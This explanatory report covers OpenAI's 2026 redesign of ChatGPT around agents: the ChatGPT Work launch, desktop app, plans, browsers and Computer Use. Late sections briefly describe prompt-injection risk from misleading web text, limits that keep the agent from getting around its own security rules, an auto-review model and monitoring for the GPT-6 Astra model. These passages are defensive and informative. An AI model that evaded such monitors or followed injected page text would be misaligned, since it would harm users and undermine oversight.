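# OpenAI's redesigned ChatGPT: what shipped after June 2026 and how it was received

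## What OpenAI was reported to be planning in June 2026

In 2026 OpenAI began to rebuild ChatGPT as what the company calls a super app, a single product that does work for people as well as answering their questions. The Financial Times described the plan on 7 June. OpenAI launched the first large piece, an agent named ChatGPT Work, on 9 July with the announcement *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

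### ChatGPT, Codex and agents

ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In its ordinary mode, called Chat, a person types or speaks a request, a language model writes a reply, and the system waits for the next message. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. At the end of March 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, according to figures OpenAI (2026) gave when it closed a $122 billion funding round.

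An agent runs on the same kind of model as chat, but works through a series of steps towards a goal the user sets. It picks a step, carries it out with a tool (a browser, a file, a program it has just written), and uses the result to pick the next one, until it finishes or needs the user's input. For example, an agent could suggest a holiday itinerary, as chat can, and then book the flights.

OpenAI had tried this before with Operator, an agent that browsed websites and filled in forms, but it largely failed to catch on, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core product, told her that Operator came too early and the models were not ready. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), the agent mode that OpenAI launched in 2025 reportedly lost most of its users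 because nobody knew what it was for. Both explanations may be right, but better models would not make the agent's purpose clearer to users.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did much better. It dates from April 2025 and got its own desktop app in early 2026. A developer describes a change to a program, and Codex edits the files, tests the result and presents its changes for review. Several agents can work at once, each in its own thread and on its own copy of the code, so they don't overwrite one another's work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app*, an agent can by default edit only the files in the folder or branch where it is working, and must ask before running commands that need wider permissions, such as network access. Users can also give Codex "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job, and can set it to run on a schedule.

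Not much of that is specific to programming. OpenAI reasoned that code controls everything else on a computer, so an agent that writes good code can also build a spreadsheet or pull figures from a sales database. On 2 June 2026 the company released six sets of plugins (packages that connect Codex to outside software) for jobs such as sales, data analysis and investment banking. OpenAI reported in *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) that more than 5 million people were by then using Codex each week, up from just over 2 million at the end of March, and that about 20% of them were not developers. That share counts people by occupation, and an analyst may well use Codex to write code, so it does not measure how much of the work had moved beyond programming. In March The Decoder had guessed that such work was still a low single-digit percentage of the total.

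### What "super app" means

The model for the term is WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that people also use to pay, shop, order food and hail cars. Outside companies supply many of these services as mini-apps, small programs that run inside the host app. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of super-app security, a mini-app can start a payment or pair a Bluetooth device through the host, which also stores data such as users' phone numbers and addresses.

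The host also confirms the user's identity. WeChat encrypts a person's WeChat ID together with the mini-app's ID to produce an identifier that stays the same each time the person returns to that mini-app but is different for every other mini-app, according to *Measuring the Leakage and Exploitability of Authentication Secrets in Super-apps* (2023). A noodle shop can therefore recognise a regular customer without building its own login system.

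When OpenAI described its own super app in March, it listed ChatGPT, Codex, web browsing and its other agents, but not payments or identity. Sottiaux told Nolan that OpenAI aimed less to copy WeChat than to build a "personal AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can do. Sottiaux uses "personal AGI" to mean a single interface that gains abilities and adapts to its user over time.

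A WeChat user opens each mini-app in turn, while in OpenAI's design the user states a goal and the agent opens the other software. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, Dresser (2026), OpenAI's chief revenue officer, described employees working with agents that act across tools the employees already use. Those tools could keep their own accounts and billing, so OpenAI would not need a wallet like WeChat's for this.

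### From a desktop app to ChatGPT everywhere

OpenAI had spent 2025 announcing separate products: the video app Sora, the web browser Atlas, shopping features, and a hardware device with the designer Jony Ive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, compared the approach to betting on a series of startups. Sora briefly topped Apple's App Store, but then its usage went flat. By mid-March 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran the applications side of the company, was warning staff against "side quests", according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal.

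On 19 March OpenAI confirmed a Journal report that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one desktop super app. Simo had told employees in a memo that the company was "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks" (a stack is the set of software layers beneath a product). She wrote that this fragmentation had slowed OpenAI down and made it harder to meet its own quality standard. Méndez and Dey (2026) reported in *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would temporarily oversee the overhaul while Simo led the sales team.

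The Journal, quoted at length in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is building a desktop ‘superapp’ for macOS*, reported that OpenAI would first give Codex abilities for office tasks beyond coding, then bring ChatGPT and Atlas into the same app. It also reported that the mobile ChatGPT app would stay as it was. Quartz reported that OpenAI said the mobile app was not part of the consolidation.

In its funding announcement of 31 March, OpenAI described a "unified AI superapp" but did not mention the desktop or say which devices the app would run on. The omission may have been loose drafting, and press accounts as late as May still gave the order of work from March.

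Simo went on medical leave in early April, and in May Brockman took permanent charge of product. He wrote to staff that OpenAI would "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. Sottiaux, the engineer who had built up Codex, took over the core product for consumers, businesses and developers, which in effect put the coding side of the company in charge of ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT, moved to enterprise products.

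In a livestream on 2 June, OpenAI extended the plan to phones, saying it would put Codex into the ChatGPT app everywhere "in the next few weeks". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI putting Codex inside ChatGPT, 6 new business plugins now available* took this to mean that ChatGPT would gain Codex's abilities, not that the two apps would merge. A day later, The Information reported that OpenAI would combine the two in the coming weeks, as Goria (2026) noted in *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*. Anyone following closely knew most of the story before the Financial Times published it, as the technology writer M.G. Siegler roughly said in *Chat is dead*.

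### The Financial Times report of 7 June

The newspaper drew on more than a dozen current and former employees and called the redesign the biggest since ChatGPT's launch. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment. Going by Reuters' summary, *OpenAI plans ChatGPT 'superapp' overhaul ahead of listing, FT reports* (2026), and by the passages that Siegler quotes, five of the forecasts were definite enough for an outsider to check later:

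1. The rollout would begin in the coming weeks. The newspaper gave no date; ChatGPT Work arrived 32 days later.
2. The first changes would appear on ChatGPT's website and in its mobile apps. In March OpenAI had said that the mobile app would not change.
3. Codex would get more prominence and more resources. Only the prominence is visible from outside the company.
4. New prompts and features in the interface would steer users toward coding tools and image generation.
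5. The same prompts would direct users to apps from outside partners. The examples were Canva, a design service, and Booking.com, a travel site.

OpenAI had already said some of this publicly. The livestream covered the timing and the arrival of Codex in ChatGPT. Two of the six Codex plugins released on 2 June included Canva among their tools, and OpenAI wrote that day that it was working toward letting partners deploy their own plugins in both Codex and ChatGPT. For the steering prompts, though, the newspaper cited unnamed "people familiar with the plans".

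OpenAI intended to drop those prompts over time, expecting its models to work out what a user wanted without them. If people had abandoned the earlier agent mode because they could not tell what it was for, the prompts were a sensible fix, but also an admission by OpenAI that its models could not yet infer what users wanted. Siegler concluded that the partners should expect the redesign to push them into the background again once the prompts are gone. The newspaper gave no date for removing the prompts, so the plan is a statement of intent more than a forecast.

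The report also said that companies accounted for about 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI expected the share to reach half by the end of the year. OpenAI had published much the same expectation in March.

Some summaries combined the March plan with the June report. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*, published a day after the Financial Times article, credited the newspaper with the news about Canva and Booking.com but also said that the mobile app was not changing and that the overhaul was "desktop-first". Those two claims match the Journal's March report but conflict with the text that Siegler quotes, in which the changes start on the website and on phones. The plans were partly compatible, since OpenAI could build a combined desktop app and also bring agents to the web and phones, and in July it did both. But the March account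 of the mobile app was out of date by the time Harvey repeated it.

### "Chat is dead", and what executives said by name

The Financial Times quoted an unnamed senior OpenAI employee as saying "Chat is dead". The remark is decent evidence of the mood inside OpenAI but poor evidence of a product decision. Siegler used it as his title, but pointed out that nothing else in the FT article suggested OpenAI would take chat away. He thought the company might keep chat as the starting point and use it to lead people to the services it would rather promote.

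Sottiaux was milder on the record, telling the newspaper that OpenAI was building toward a personal agent that could help users in all parts of their lives, including work. People would reach it by phone, desktop or web, or talk to it in the car. Alex Embiricos, OpenAI's head of enterprise product, went further. He thought that once AGI exists, people will probably deal with "a single entity" instead of many brands.

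Two weeks later, at the Viva Tech conference in Paris, Sottiaux gave Nolan a fuller account. He said Codex would power the new ChatGPT because it had become general enough to serve people who do not write software. A single agent would handle anything from a quick question to planning and booking a complicated trip or building a custom app to help a child learn trigonometry. Building the app would require programming, though a parent would probably not think of the request that way. Because the agent would also answer quick questions, Sottiaux, the executive in charge of the product, was describing chat as one of its functions.

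Nolan's article gives no launch date. In it, Sottiaux argued that the newer models could use a much larger set of tools than Operator and make sense of ambiguous instructions. He said OpenAI could also give them more permissions because they followed a user's intentions more accurately.

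## What launched on 9 July 2026 and who could use it

In the month between the Financial Times report and the launch, OpenAI made several smaller changes to ChatGPT that helped prepare it for the agent. This connection is partly hindsight, because OpenAI updates ChatGPT almost every week and did not present these changes as parts of a redesign.

### The June releases

The first change came on 10 June, three days after the newspaper's story. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Pro users got a simpler model picker, the menu that sets how long the model reasons before it answers. "Thinking Light" was removed, "Thinking Standard" became Medium, "Thinking Extended" became High, and "Thinking Heavy" became Extra High, which was available only on the Pro plans. Users could also let Instant, the setting for fast replies, switch to Medium automatically when a question needed more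 reasoning.

On 17 June OpenAI gave scheduled tasks their own page. A scheduled task is a request that ChatGPT carries out later, such as a reminder or a weekly summary. The page showed when each task would next run and let the user pause, edit or delete it. Tasks could run at most once an hour. They could also monitor the web or a connected app and notify the user only when they found something worth reporting. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got the update. In the same release OpenAI ended Pulse, which had sent Pro subscribers daily updates. Subscribers kept it for another 14 days, and OpenAI suggested scheduling a daily briefing instead.

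OpenAI added a permissions setting a day later. Users could have ChatGPT ask every time before it used a connected app, before it made any change, or only before important changes. An agent that stops for approval at every step is not much use for a job that takes hours, so OpenAI needed something like this before it could launch Work.

On 25 June, Codex Remote came out of preview. It lets people use the ChatGPT phone app to start or continue a Codex task on their own Mac or Windows computer, check its progress and approve actions. The agent runs on the computer, which has to stay awake and online. OpenAI had offered the feature on every plan, including Free, since the preview began in May. The June release mainly added a safer way to pair each phone with each computer, using a QR code.

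### What OpenAI launched

The centre of the 9 July launch was ChatGPT Work, an agent for jobs that end in a finished document, spreadsheet, presentation, report or website. It breaks a long job into smaller steps and can keep going for hours, while the user follows along, answers questions and approves important actions. Work could also run the scheduled tasks that OpenAI had reorganised in June. OpenAI said at launch that an event, such as an email with new feedback, could start one of these tasks. The release notes first list triggers for Gmail, Slack and GitHub on 25 August, so event triggers may not have been available at launch.

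The new desktop app for macOS and Windows put Chat, Work and Codex in one program. On a computer, Work could use local files and programs with the user's permission, and click and type in those programs through the Computer Use feature. The app also had its own web browser. The German technology site ifun.de tried it the next day. Its article *OpenAI bündelt Codex, ChatGPT Work und Browser in einer App* (Chris, 2026) listed the browser's features, including multiple tabs, downloads, a password manager and passkey support.

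In Codex, developers could also now edit code directly in a diff (a view that shows which lines have changed) and keep several code repositories in one project. They could review pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared program, in a side panel.

Work ran on GPT-5.6, a new family of three models that OpenAI released to the public the same day. Sol was the most powerful, Luna was the fastest, and Terra was a compromise between the two. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) also described an "ultra" mode, in which Sol works harder on a task and hands parts of it to other models.

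Developers who use the models directly pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A million tokens of output cost $30 from Sol, $15 from Terra and $6 from Luna, according to figures from the developer Simon Willison in Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users could also choose among several levels of reasoning for each model. Axios called the result "a jumble of new model names, reasoning levels and subscription tiers". OpenAI had simplified the choices in chat only a month before, but its agent now had a new set of options.

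Sites, which went into public beta, turns a request into an interactive website or small web app. OpenAI's examples were dashboards, project trackers and launch calendars. The user describes the site, adds any files or data it needs, and checks a private preview before publishing. Business and Enterprise customers already had Sites, but could share their sites only with people in their own workspace. From 9 July they could publish to anyone with the link, although an Enterprise administrator had to allow it first. People could start a site in Work on the web, or in Work or Codex on the desktop.

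Finally, a Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory, which had listed the outside services that ChatGPT could connect to. A plugin can combine such a connection with templates for a particular workflow and with skills, the reusable instructions that Codex users already had. Existing connections kept working. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would choose a suitable plugin based on the wording of a request, or the user could type "@" and the name of an app.

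Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* that OpenAI's "long-awaited super app" had arrived. OpenAI did not use the term "super app" in its own announcement and called the launch a "first step" towards a broader vision for ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI announced that the Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August. The company had planned in March to merge Atlas into the super app, but it instead rebuilt some of the browser's functions elsewhere and discontinued it. Chris noted that Atlas had come out only the previous autumn.

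Atlas users had a month to move. They could export cookies and passwords to the new ChatGPT app and bookmarks to Google's Chrome browser, but they had to save any important pages from their open tabs and history themselves.

OpenAI offered two replacements, the browser inside the desktop app and an updated extension that puts ChatGPT in Chrome's sidebar. The extension can use the page on screen and any text the user selects, manage tabs, and work with local files. It is probably the closer substitute for someone who liked having ChatGPT beside an ordinary web page, though it means going back to Google's browser.

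On 9 July, OpenAI also began closing group chats, in which several people share one conversation with ChatGPT. Users could no longer start a group chat, turn an existing conversation into one, or join one through an invitation link. Existing groups could continue for the time being. OpenAI said that members would still be able to see their messages and files once a group became read-only, but it did not say when that would happen or why it was closing the feature.

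### Who could use what

Access depended on the plan and device, and access to Sites also depended on the country. The table shows access at launch, as OpenAI described it in its announcement and release notes.

| Plan | Work on web and mobile | Desktop app with Chat, Work and Codex | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | Yes, from 9 July | No |
| Plus | Over the following days | Yes, from 9 July | Over the following days |
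| Pro and Pro Lite | Rollout began 9 July | Yes, from 9 July | Rollout began 9 July |
| Business | Over the following days | Yes, from 9 July | Already had it; public publishing new |
| Enterprise | Two-week preview, off by default | Yes, from 9 July | Already had it; public publishing needed an administrator's approval |
| Edu | Two-week preview, off by default | Yes, from 9 July | Rollout began 9 July |
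| Regions | All supported regions | Worldwide, on macOS and Windows | No public publishing or new access in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK |

The European Economic Area is the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Users there may have missed another part of the launch too. OpenAI excluded these countries when it brought Computer Use to Windows in late May, and did not say in its July announcement whether that restriction still applied.

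Axios reported on launch day that Work would come to the desktop apps first, for all tiers, and to the web later. That was true for Plus and Business customers, but Pro subscribers could start getting it on the web and their phones the same day. OpenAI also included Enterprise and Edu in this first group, though Work on the web and mobile stayed off by default in their workspaces during the preview, and administrators could opt out before it switched on automatically. Many employees of large companies therefore probably got Work on the web later than people with a personal Plus subscription.

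The first row of the table is the strangest, because Free users could give Work a task in the desktop app but not on the ChatGPT website or in the phone app. Go users, who pay $8 a month, had the same restriction. According to Axios, Free and Go users got only Terra, and only in Work and Codex. Their ordinary chats stayed on an older model.

OpenAI gave no reason for the split, but where tasks run probably explains most of it. On the web and on phones, Work runs in the cloud, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, while the desktop app can also run tasks on the user's own computer. OpenAI has to supply a computer for a cloud task and keep it running, perhaps for hours, whereas a local task uses the customer's machine. OpenAI still pays to run the model in both cases, so a local task saves it only part of the cost.

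OpenAI later treated coding tasks the same way. Its *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* says that Codex comes with every plan, but that Free and Go do not include Codex Cloud, the version launched in late September that runs on OpenAI's computers. The new desktop app was also an update of the Codex app, so OpenAI was adding Work to a program that Free users could already use.

OpenAI's launch announcement said that every plan, "including Free", had all three parts of the desktop app, but it is unclear how long Free and Go users kept Work there. A later OpenAI help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, has a table of where each plan can use GPT-5.6. It lists Free and Go under Codex, with Terra, but not under Work. Either OpenAI narrowed their access after July or the table is incomplete.

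### How existing users moved

Codex app users had the easier move. They installed an update, and the program became the new ChatGPT app. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* told them to expect their chats and projects to remain. The app still opened in Codex for them, and they could keep the Codex icon. Axios reported that Sottiaux assured developers the Codex desktop app was not going away. That was true of what the program could do, but it was now called ChatGPT.

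To get the new app, people who used the existing ChatGPT app had to download a separate program. A prompt in the old app directed them to it, and they signed in with the same account. They could keep both apps installed, and the old one was renamed ChatGPT Classic. At launch, OpenAI did not require anyone to switch and promised that Classic would keep receiving new models, bug fixes and security patches. Work and Codex were available only in the new app.

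The desktop program called ChatGPT in July descended from Codex, and the original ChatGPT app had been renamed. This was a sensible way to build it, since Codex already supported agents and local files. It also meant that everyone except developers, who already knew Codex, had to learn a new program. Chris warned readers who had never used Codex to expect a considerable adjustment, with chat less prominent than Work and Codex. OpenAI rearranged the app a week later.

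### Timing, and the government's limits on GPT-5.6

The launch came 32 days after the Financial Times report. That fits the report's "coming weeks", but so would many other dates. OpenAI released Work a little over five weeks after making its own promise in the 2 June livestream.

The US government delayed GPT-5.6, the model behind Work, during that time. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict the model's first release. The administration was still building a framework for testing the security of new models. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributed the postponement to the government's cybersecurity concerns.

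OpenAI complied, and first gave the models to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. When it announced this preview, OpenAI said it planned a general release "in the coming weeks" and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

Further testing followed at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 that Thursday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release a model.

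ChatGPT Work ran on GPT-5.6 and came out on the same day, but the press accounts don't say that the government delayed Work as well as the model. Axios connected the administration's request to the model and described Work as launching alongside it. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job*, likewise mentioned the security review only in connection with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement of Work doesn't mention the government.

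If OpenAI had meant to release Work and GPT-5.6 together at the end of June, the request could have delayed Work by about two weeks, the length of the limited preview. That would account for roughly two of the four and a half weeks after the newspaper's report. But OpenAI had not missed an announced date for Work. The new desktop app, Sites and the Plugin Directory also had to be ready, and any of them could have determined the launch date.

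### Web and mobile against the desktop

The June report was half right about which platforms would change first. It expected the first changes on the website and mobile apps, and on 9 July the first subscribers did get a control there for switching between Chat and Work. But the desktop changed more, and for more people at once. Every plan got a new desktop program that day, with a browser and access to local files, while OpenAI introduced Work on the website and mobile apps plan by plan.

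Codex stayed on the desktop. OpenAI told users that they could not select it on the web or in the mobile app, though they could use the phone app's Remote tab to reach tasks on their own computers. The web and mobile versions instead got Work, which OpenAI had built with Codex's technology. 9to5Mac had interpreted the June livestream this way, although the ChatGPT and Codex apps did merge on the desktop.

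Most ChatGPT users would not have noticed the redesign on the web or on their phones. Going by OpenAI's March figures, only about one weekly user in 18 subscribed, and some of those were on Go. Even counting people whose employers or universities paid for their access, the large majority had no Work button on the website or in the phone app and had to install the desktop app to try the agent.

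## How the agents in ChatGPT work: Work, Codex and dots

People who had Work started it much like a chat. They set a switch to Work, typed a request and attached any files the agent would need. After that, Work differed more from chat, as a job from OpenAI's training material for sales staff shows.

### A sales brief, from request to schedule

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work for sales teams* (2026), the guide to an August webinar, gives the example of a salesperson who wants to know which deals need attention. The deals are in a spreadsheet or a CRM (a company's customer database), and the latest news about them is in emails and call notes. The salesperson first attaches the spreadsheet to an ordinary chat and asks which deals to look at today. Chat answers quickly from that one file.

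For a fuller answer, the salesperson switches to Work and types "@Sales" to select the Sales plugin. The plugin connects Work to approved tools such as the CRM and contains skills for common sales jobs, including one for prioritizing accounts. The salesperson asks for a Google Doc that ranks the open deals, with the evidence and a recommended next action for each, and then for a short Slack message linking to the document. The salesperson also tells Work not to contact customers or change the CRM.

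Without being given a list of steps, Work has to gather the deal details, recent activity, forecast notes and the criteria for each stage of a sale, compare them, rank the deals, write the document and send the message. The salesperson can follow along and intervene. In the webinar's example, the user asks midway for a section for each deal called "What I need to validate", and Work adds it without starting again.

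Work may stop for approval before it sends the Slack message, because that is the only step that affects anything outside the new document. *Get started with ChatGPT Work* (Stegall, 2026) describes a similar job that draws on a calendar, email and Slack. In that example, the user approves the message before Work sends it, even though it is addressed to them.

OpenAI tells users to check the result by tracing each recommendation back to its evidence and seeing whether Work flagged missing or stale details or made them up. For a presentation, the user can pick an important claim and ask for its exact source and a link. Stegall adds that people should open the source and verify the claim themselves. Both guides are OpenAI's own demonstrations, and neither includes an error rate or the time the job took, so it is hard to tell how much of the time saved is then spent on checking.

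Once the brief is good enough, the salesperson asks ChatGPT, in the same chat, to run it every weekday at 7:30 a.m. ChatGPT turns that request into a scheduled task, and a weekly report can be set up the same way. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends running the job once and correcting it before scheduling it. The Scheduled page keeps the latest result and a history of earlier runs.

A scheduled task created inside a project (a folder of related chats and files) cannot read the files stored there, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, so the spreadsheet is better kept in a connected service such as Google Drive. If a run needs approval to send its Slack message, it pauses until the user gives it, so a brief due at 7:30 may still be waiting when the salesperson sits down at nine. Looser permissions may avoid the delay, but the agent would then send messages without anyone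 reading them first.

A user can also save the method as a skill, including the template and corrections, and reuse it on different material. In Stegall's example, the skill stores a company's unwritten preferences, such as using red only when something is off track.

In *How to Use the New ChatGPT*, the newsletter writer aiblewmymind gave Work and Codex the same tasks, folders and rules as Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Most of the features seemed to the writer like replicas of Claude's. This is one person's comparison of features, and it does not measure which agent did the tasks better. The writer had also seen a lot of confusion online about which part of the new ChatGPT did what.

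Work started on GPT-5.6 in July, and by the end of October OpenAI had added GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol has a default context window of 500,000 tokens in Work and Codex. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and in a long job it fills up with source documents, intermediate results and the user's corrections. Users who don't want to choose a model can leave the menu on Default, which combines models and reasoning levels on one slider.

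### Cloud tasks and local tasks

ChatGPT could prepare the salesperson's brief on OpenAI's computers or, in the desktop app, on the salesperson's own. Codex has offered the same choice since September. Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced that month, run in the cloud but can also use a Mac.

| Agent | What it can reach | Where its history is | When the user's computer sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|
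| Cloud Work | Connected apps, uploaded files and websites | Web, mobile and desktop | It continues |
| Local Work | Also folders and programs on the computer, with permission | The desktop app, though the cloud may hold messages and context | It cannot continue |
| Local Codex | Local folders, code repositories, terminals and developer tools | A separate Codex history, with phone access through the Remote tab | It cannot continue |
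| Codex Cloud | The repositories and tools in an environment the user has prepared | Users can continue tasks on web, mobile and desktop | It continues |
| Dot | Connected apps, its own browser and, with permission, one Mac at a time | A single conversation on all devices | It continues, but without the Mac |

Like any other task, a scheduled task can run in the cloud while the laptop is shut if it needs only connected services. If it needs a local file, or a skill saved only on that computer, the computer has to stay on with the desktop app running.

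OpenAI wrote in its notes for 16 July that local conversations "stay on your computer", but by October it was warning that the cloud may store messages and task context even when the work runs locally. The later wording is more plausible because the model runs on OpenAI's servers for both local and cloud work, so anything it reads must be sent there. "Local" describes where the agent opens files and runs programs, and does not guarantee that a company's data stays on its own machines.

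Local work is still useful for large files. go9x's *How to Use ChatGPT Effectively at Work*, a blog guide, describes a test with five CSV files (tables saved as plain text) containing hundreds of thousands of rows. ChatGPT in the browser rejected the upload, while the desktop app read the files from the disk. According to the guide, the app did not upload them anywhere. That is probably true of the files as a whole, since an agent can write a short program to add up a column without the model reading every row. But the totals, and any rows the model read, would have gone to OpenAI.

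In May, OpenAI let Codex operate programs on a Mac that is locked with its screen off, so that people could send it tasks from their phones. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes a message on the locked screen that Codex is using the Mac, with a prompt to press any key or click to unlock. Users have to turn the feature on. When they do, Codex installs a plug-in that takes part in the Mac's own unlocking process, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*. That is a lot of access to give an agent for convenience, and people who only need connected apps can avoid it by running the task in the cloud.

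### Browsers and Computer Use

Plugins exchange data with a service directly, and OpenAI recommends using them where they exist. Without a plugin, the agent has to use a website or program through the same buttons and forms as a person.

Work has a remote browser in the cloud, which at launch could open only public pages. It could look for flights, check whether a nearby shop had an item, or ask businesses for quotes through their public forms. It could not sign in, use a password manager or pay, and it stopped when a site required any of these, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Some sites also block automated visitors or show them a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. OpenAI also listed two bugs: on iPhones a task could seem stuck after the user approved an action, and the final screenshot was sometimes blank even when the task had worked.

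The ban on signing in kept Work from doing many of the errands people would most like to hand over, but OpenAI lifted it for Plus and Pro users on 25 August. When Work reaches a login page, it shows the page to the user, who types in the password and any security code. OpenAI says the model never sees these details and ChatGPT does not store them. Work can then fill in a passport renewal form or look up the cost of an X-ray on an insurer's website. It asks for confirmation before completing a booking or payment.

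The agent may stay signed in to the site for later tasks. This saves the user from logging in every time, but it also lets the agent return to the account without the user entering the password again. Users can delete browsing data for one site or all sites in the settings.

With these changes, the cloud browser replaced the 2025 agent mode. OpenAI has since withdrawn that mode and, in *ChatGPT agent*, directs people to Work and the cloud browser.

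Desktop users can also watch the agent in the desktop app's browser and leave comments on a page. With the Chrome extension, the agent can work in the user's regular browser, on sites where the user is already signed in. On 31 August, OpenAI extended the extension's support to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. The same day, it added support for WebMCP to the desktop app's browser. WebMCP lets a website supply tools that an agent can use directly, so the agent has less need to find the right button on sites that support it.

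Computer Use does the same for desktop programs. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the agent can, for example, find the over-budget categories in a Numbers spreadsheet or start a playlist in Spotify. On a Mac, the user must grant the agent separate system permissions to see the screen and control programs. ChatGPT then asks before using each program, unless the user has chosen to always allow that program.

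The agent cannot take some actions even with the user's permission. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, which describes the feature as it worked in Codex before the July launch, says that the agent cannot operate terminal programs or Codex itself, because doing so might let it get around its own security rules. It also cannot log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts.

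Much of the risk comes from what the agent may do. A web page can contain text written to mislead the agent, and websites treat the agent's clicks as the user's own. OpenAI advises people to close sensitive programs, give the agent one clearly defined job at a time, and stay at the computer for anything involving payments, passwords or account settings. This advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with the idea of an agent that works alone for hours.

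Computer Use also varies between operating systems. On a Mac, it can run in the background while the user does something else. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, reported that the Windows version, released on 29 May, worked in the foreground with visible programs, so a Windows user may have to leave the machine alone until the agent has finished. A Linux version of the desktop app, released in public preview on 14 August, could use a browser but not other desktop programs.

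### Automatic review and administrators' controls

Approval prompts work only if people read them, and many people would rather not have them. In September, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to Health, its feature for medical records and fitness data, so that ChatGPT could use the data without asking each time. OpenAI's explanation was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting. The figure suggests that most people will switch off a prompt they see often, although letting ChatGPT read data is less risky than letting it send an email, and sensitive actions still needed approval.

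OpenAI therefore also has its most advanced models review important actions that involve connected tools before the agent carries them out, a system it calls auto-review. OpenAI says the main aim is to stop the agent from sharing sensitive information without authorisation. The launch announcement gives no figures for how many harmful actions the reviewer catches or how many harmless ones it blocks. The reviewer may also miss some of the same problems the agent misses, particularly if both models come from the same family.

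GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, came with further monitoring that looks for cases in which an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. The monitoring can pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide what to do. Astra needed closer watching than earlier models because it was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says it trained the model to respect security boundaries and resist attempts to bypass safeguards.

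An organisation's administrators can turn cloud Work, local Work and local Codex on or off separately, with different settings for different roles. If they allow only local Work, employees can use the agent in the desktop app but cannot start tasks on OpenAI's servers. Codex Cloud has its own access setting. Other controls cover plugins, browser use, network access and sensitive actions in connected systems. Chat remains available regardless of these settings.

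Companies can also retrieve records of Work conversations and actions through OpenAI's Compliance API, which connects to their own monitoring software. By November these records included scheduled tasks, but not the links that employees use to share them. This is a small gap, but a shared link contains the full instructions for the task. Only members of a company workspace can open links created in it.

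### What OpenAI added from July to October

The first version of Work could run for hours, but for most purposes the user had to start it and type the instructions. Additions over the next four months gave users more ways to start the agent and gave the agent more to work with.

| Date (2026) | Feature | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Voice in Work and Codex | Desktop app users with access to Voice and to Work or Codex; Work on web and mobile followed on 23 September |
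| 13 August | Computer History | Pro, Business and Enterprise, on Macs; Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK followed on 20 August |
| 25 August | Tasks triggered by Gmail, Slack or GitHub | Plus and Pro; Business, Enterprise and Edu had access by late October |
| 25 August | Work on signed-in websites | Plus and Pro |
| 29 September | Codex Cloud | Plans above Free and Go |
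| 29 September | Dots | Adults on Pro and Business Premium, with a beta for Enterprise; no Pro access in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK at first |
| 28 October | Texting a dot | Pro users in the US, in beta |

**Voice** lets people talk to the agent, interrupt it and start several tasks. If they end the call before a task finishes, Work can carry on in text. On the web and on phones, spoken approval does not count, so users have to tap the screen to approve an action. A driver can therefore start a task but may have to park before it can finish.

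**Computer History** gives ChatGPT a record of the user's activity in chosen apps and websites, so it can interpret requests such as "find the planning document I was working on yesterday". According to OpenAI, it records interaction events but takes no screenshots, screen recordings or audio. It excludes private browsing. It is off by default, requires ChatGPT's memory feature, and lets users inspect or delete entries. In a company, an administrator must allow it first.

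Such a record can also include other people's words. OpenAI recommends pausing the feature during sensitive communications unless everyone involved has agreed. The user is responsible for this, since a colleague in the conversation has no easy way of knowing that the feature is on.

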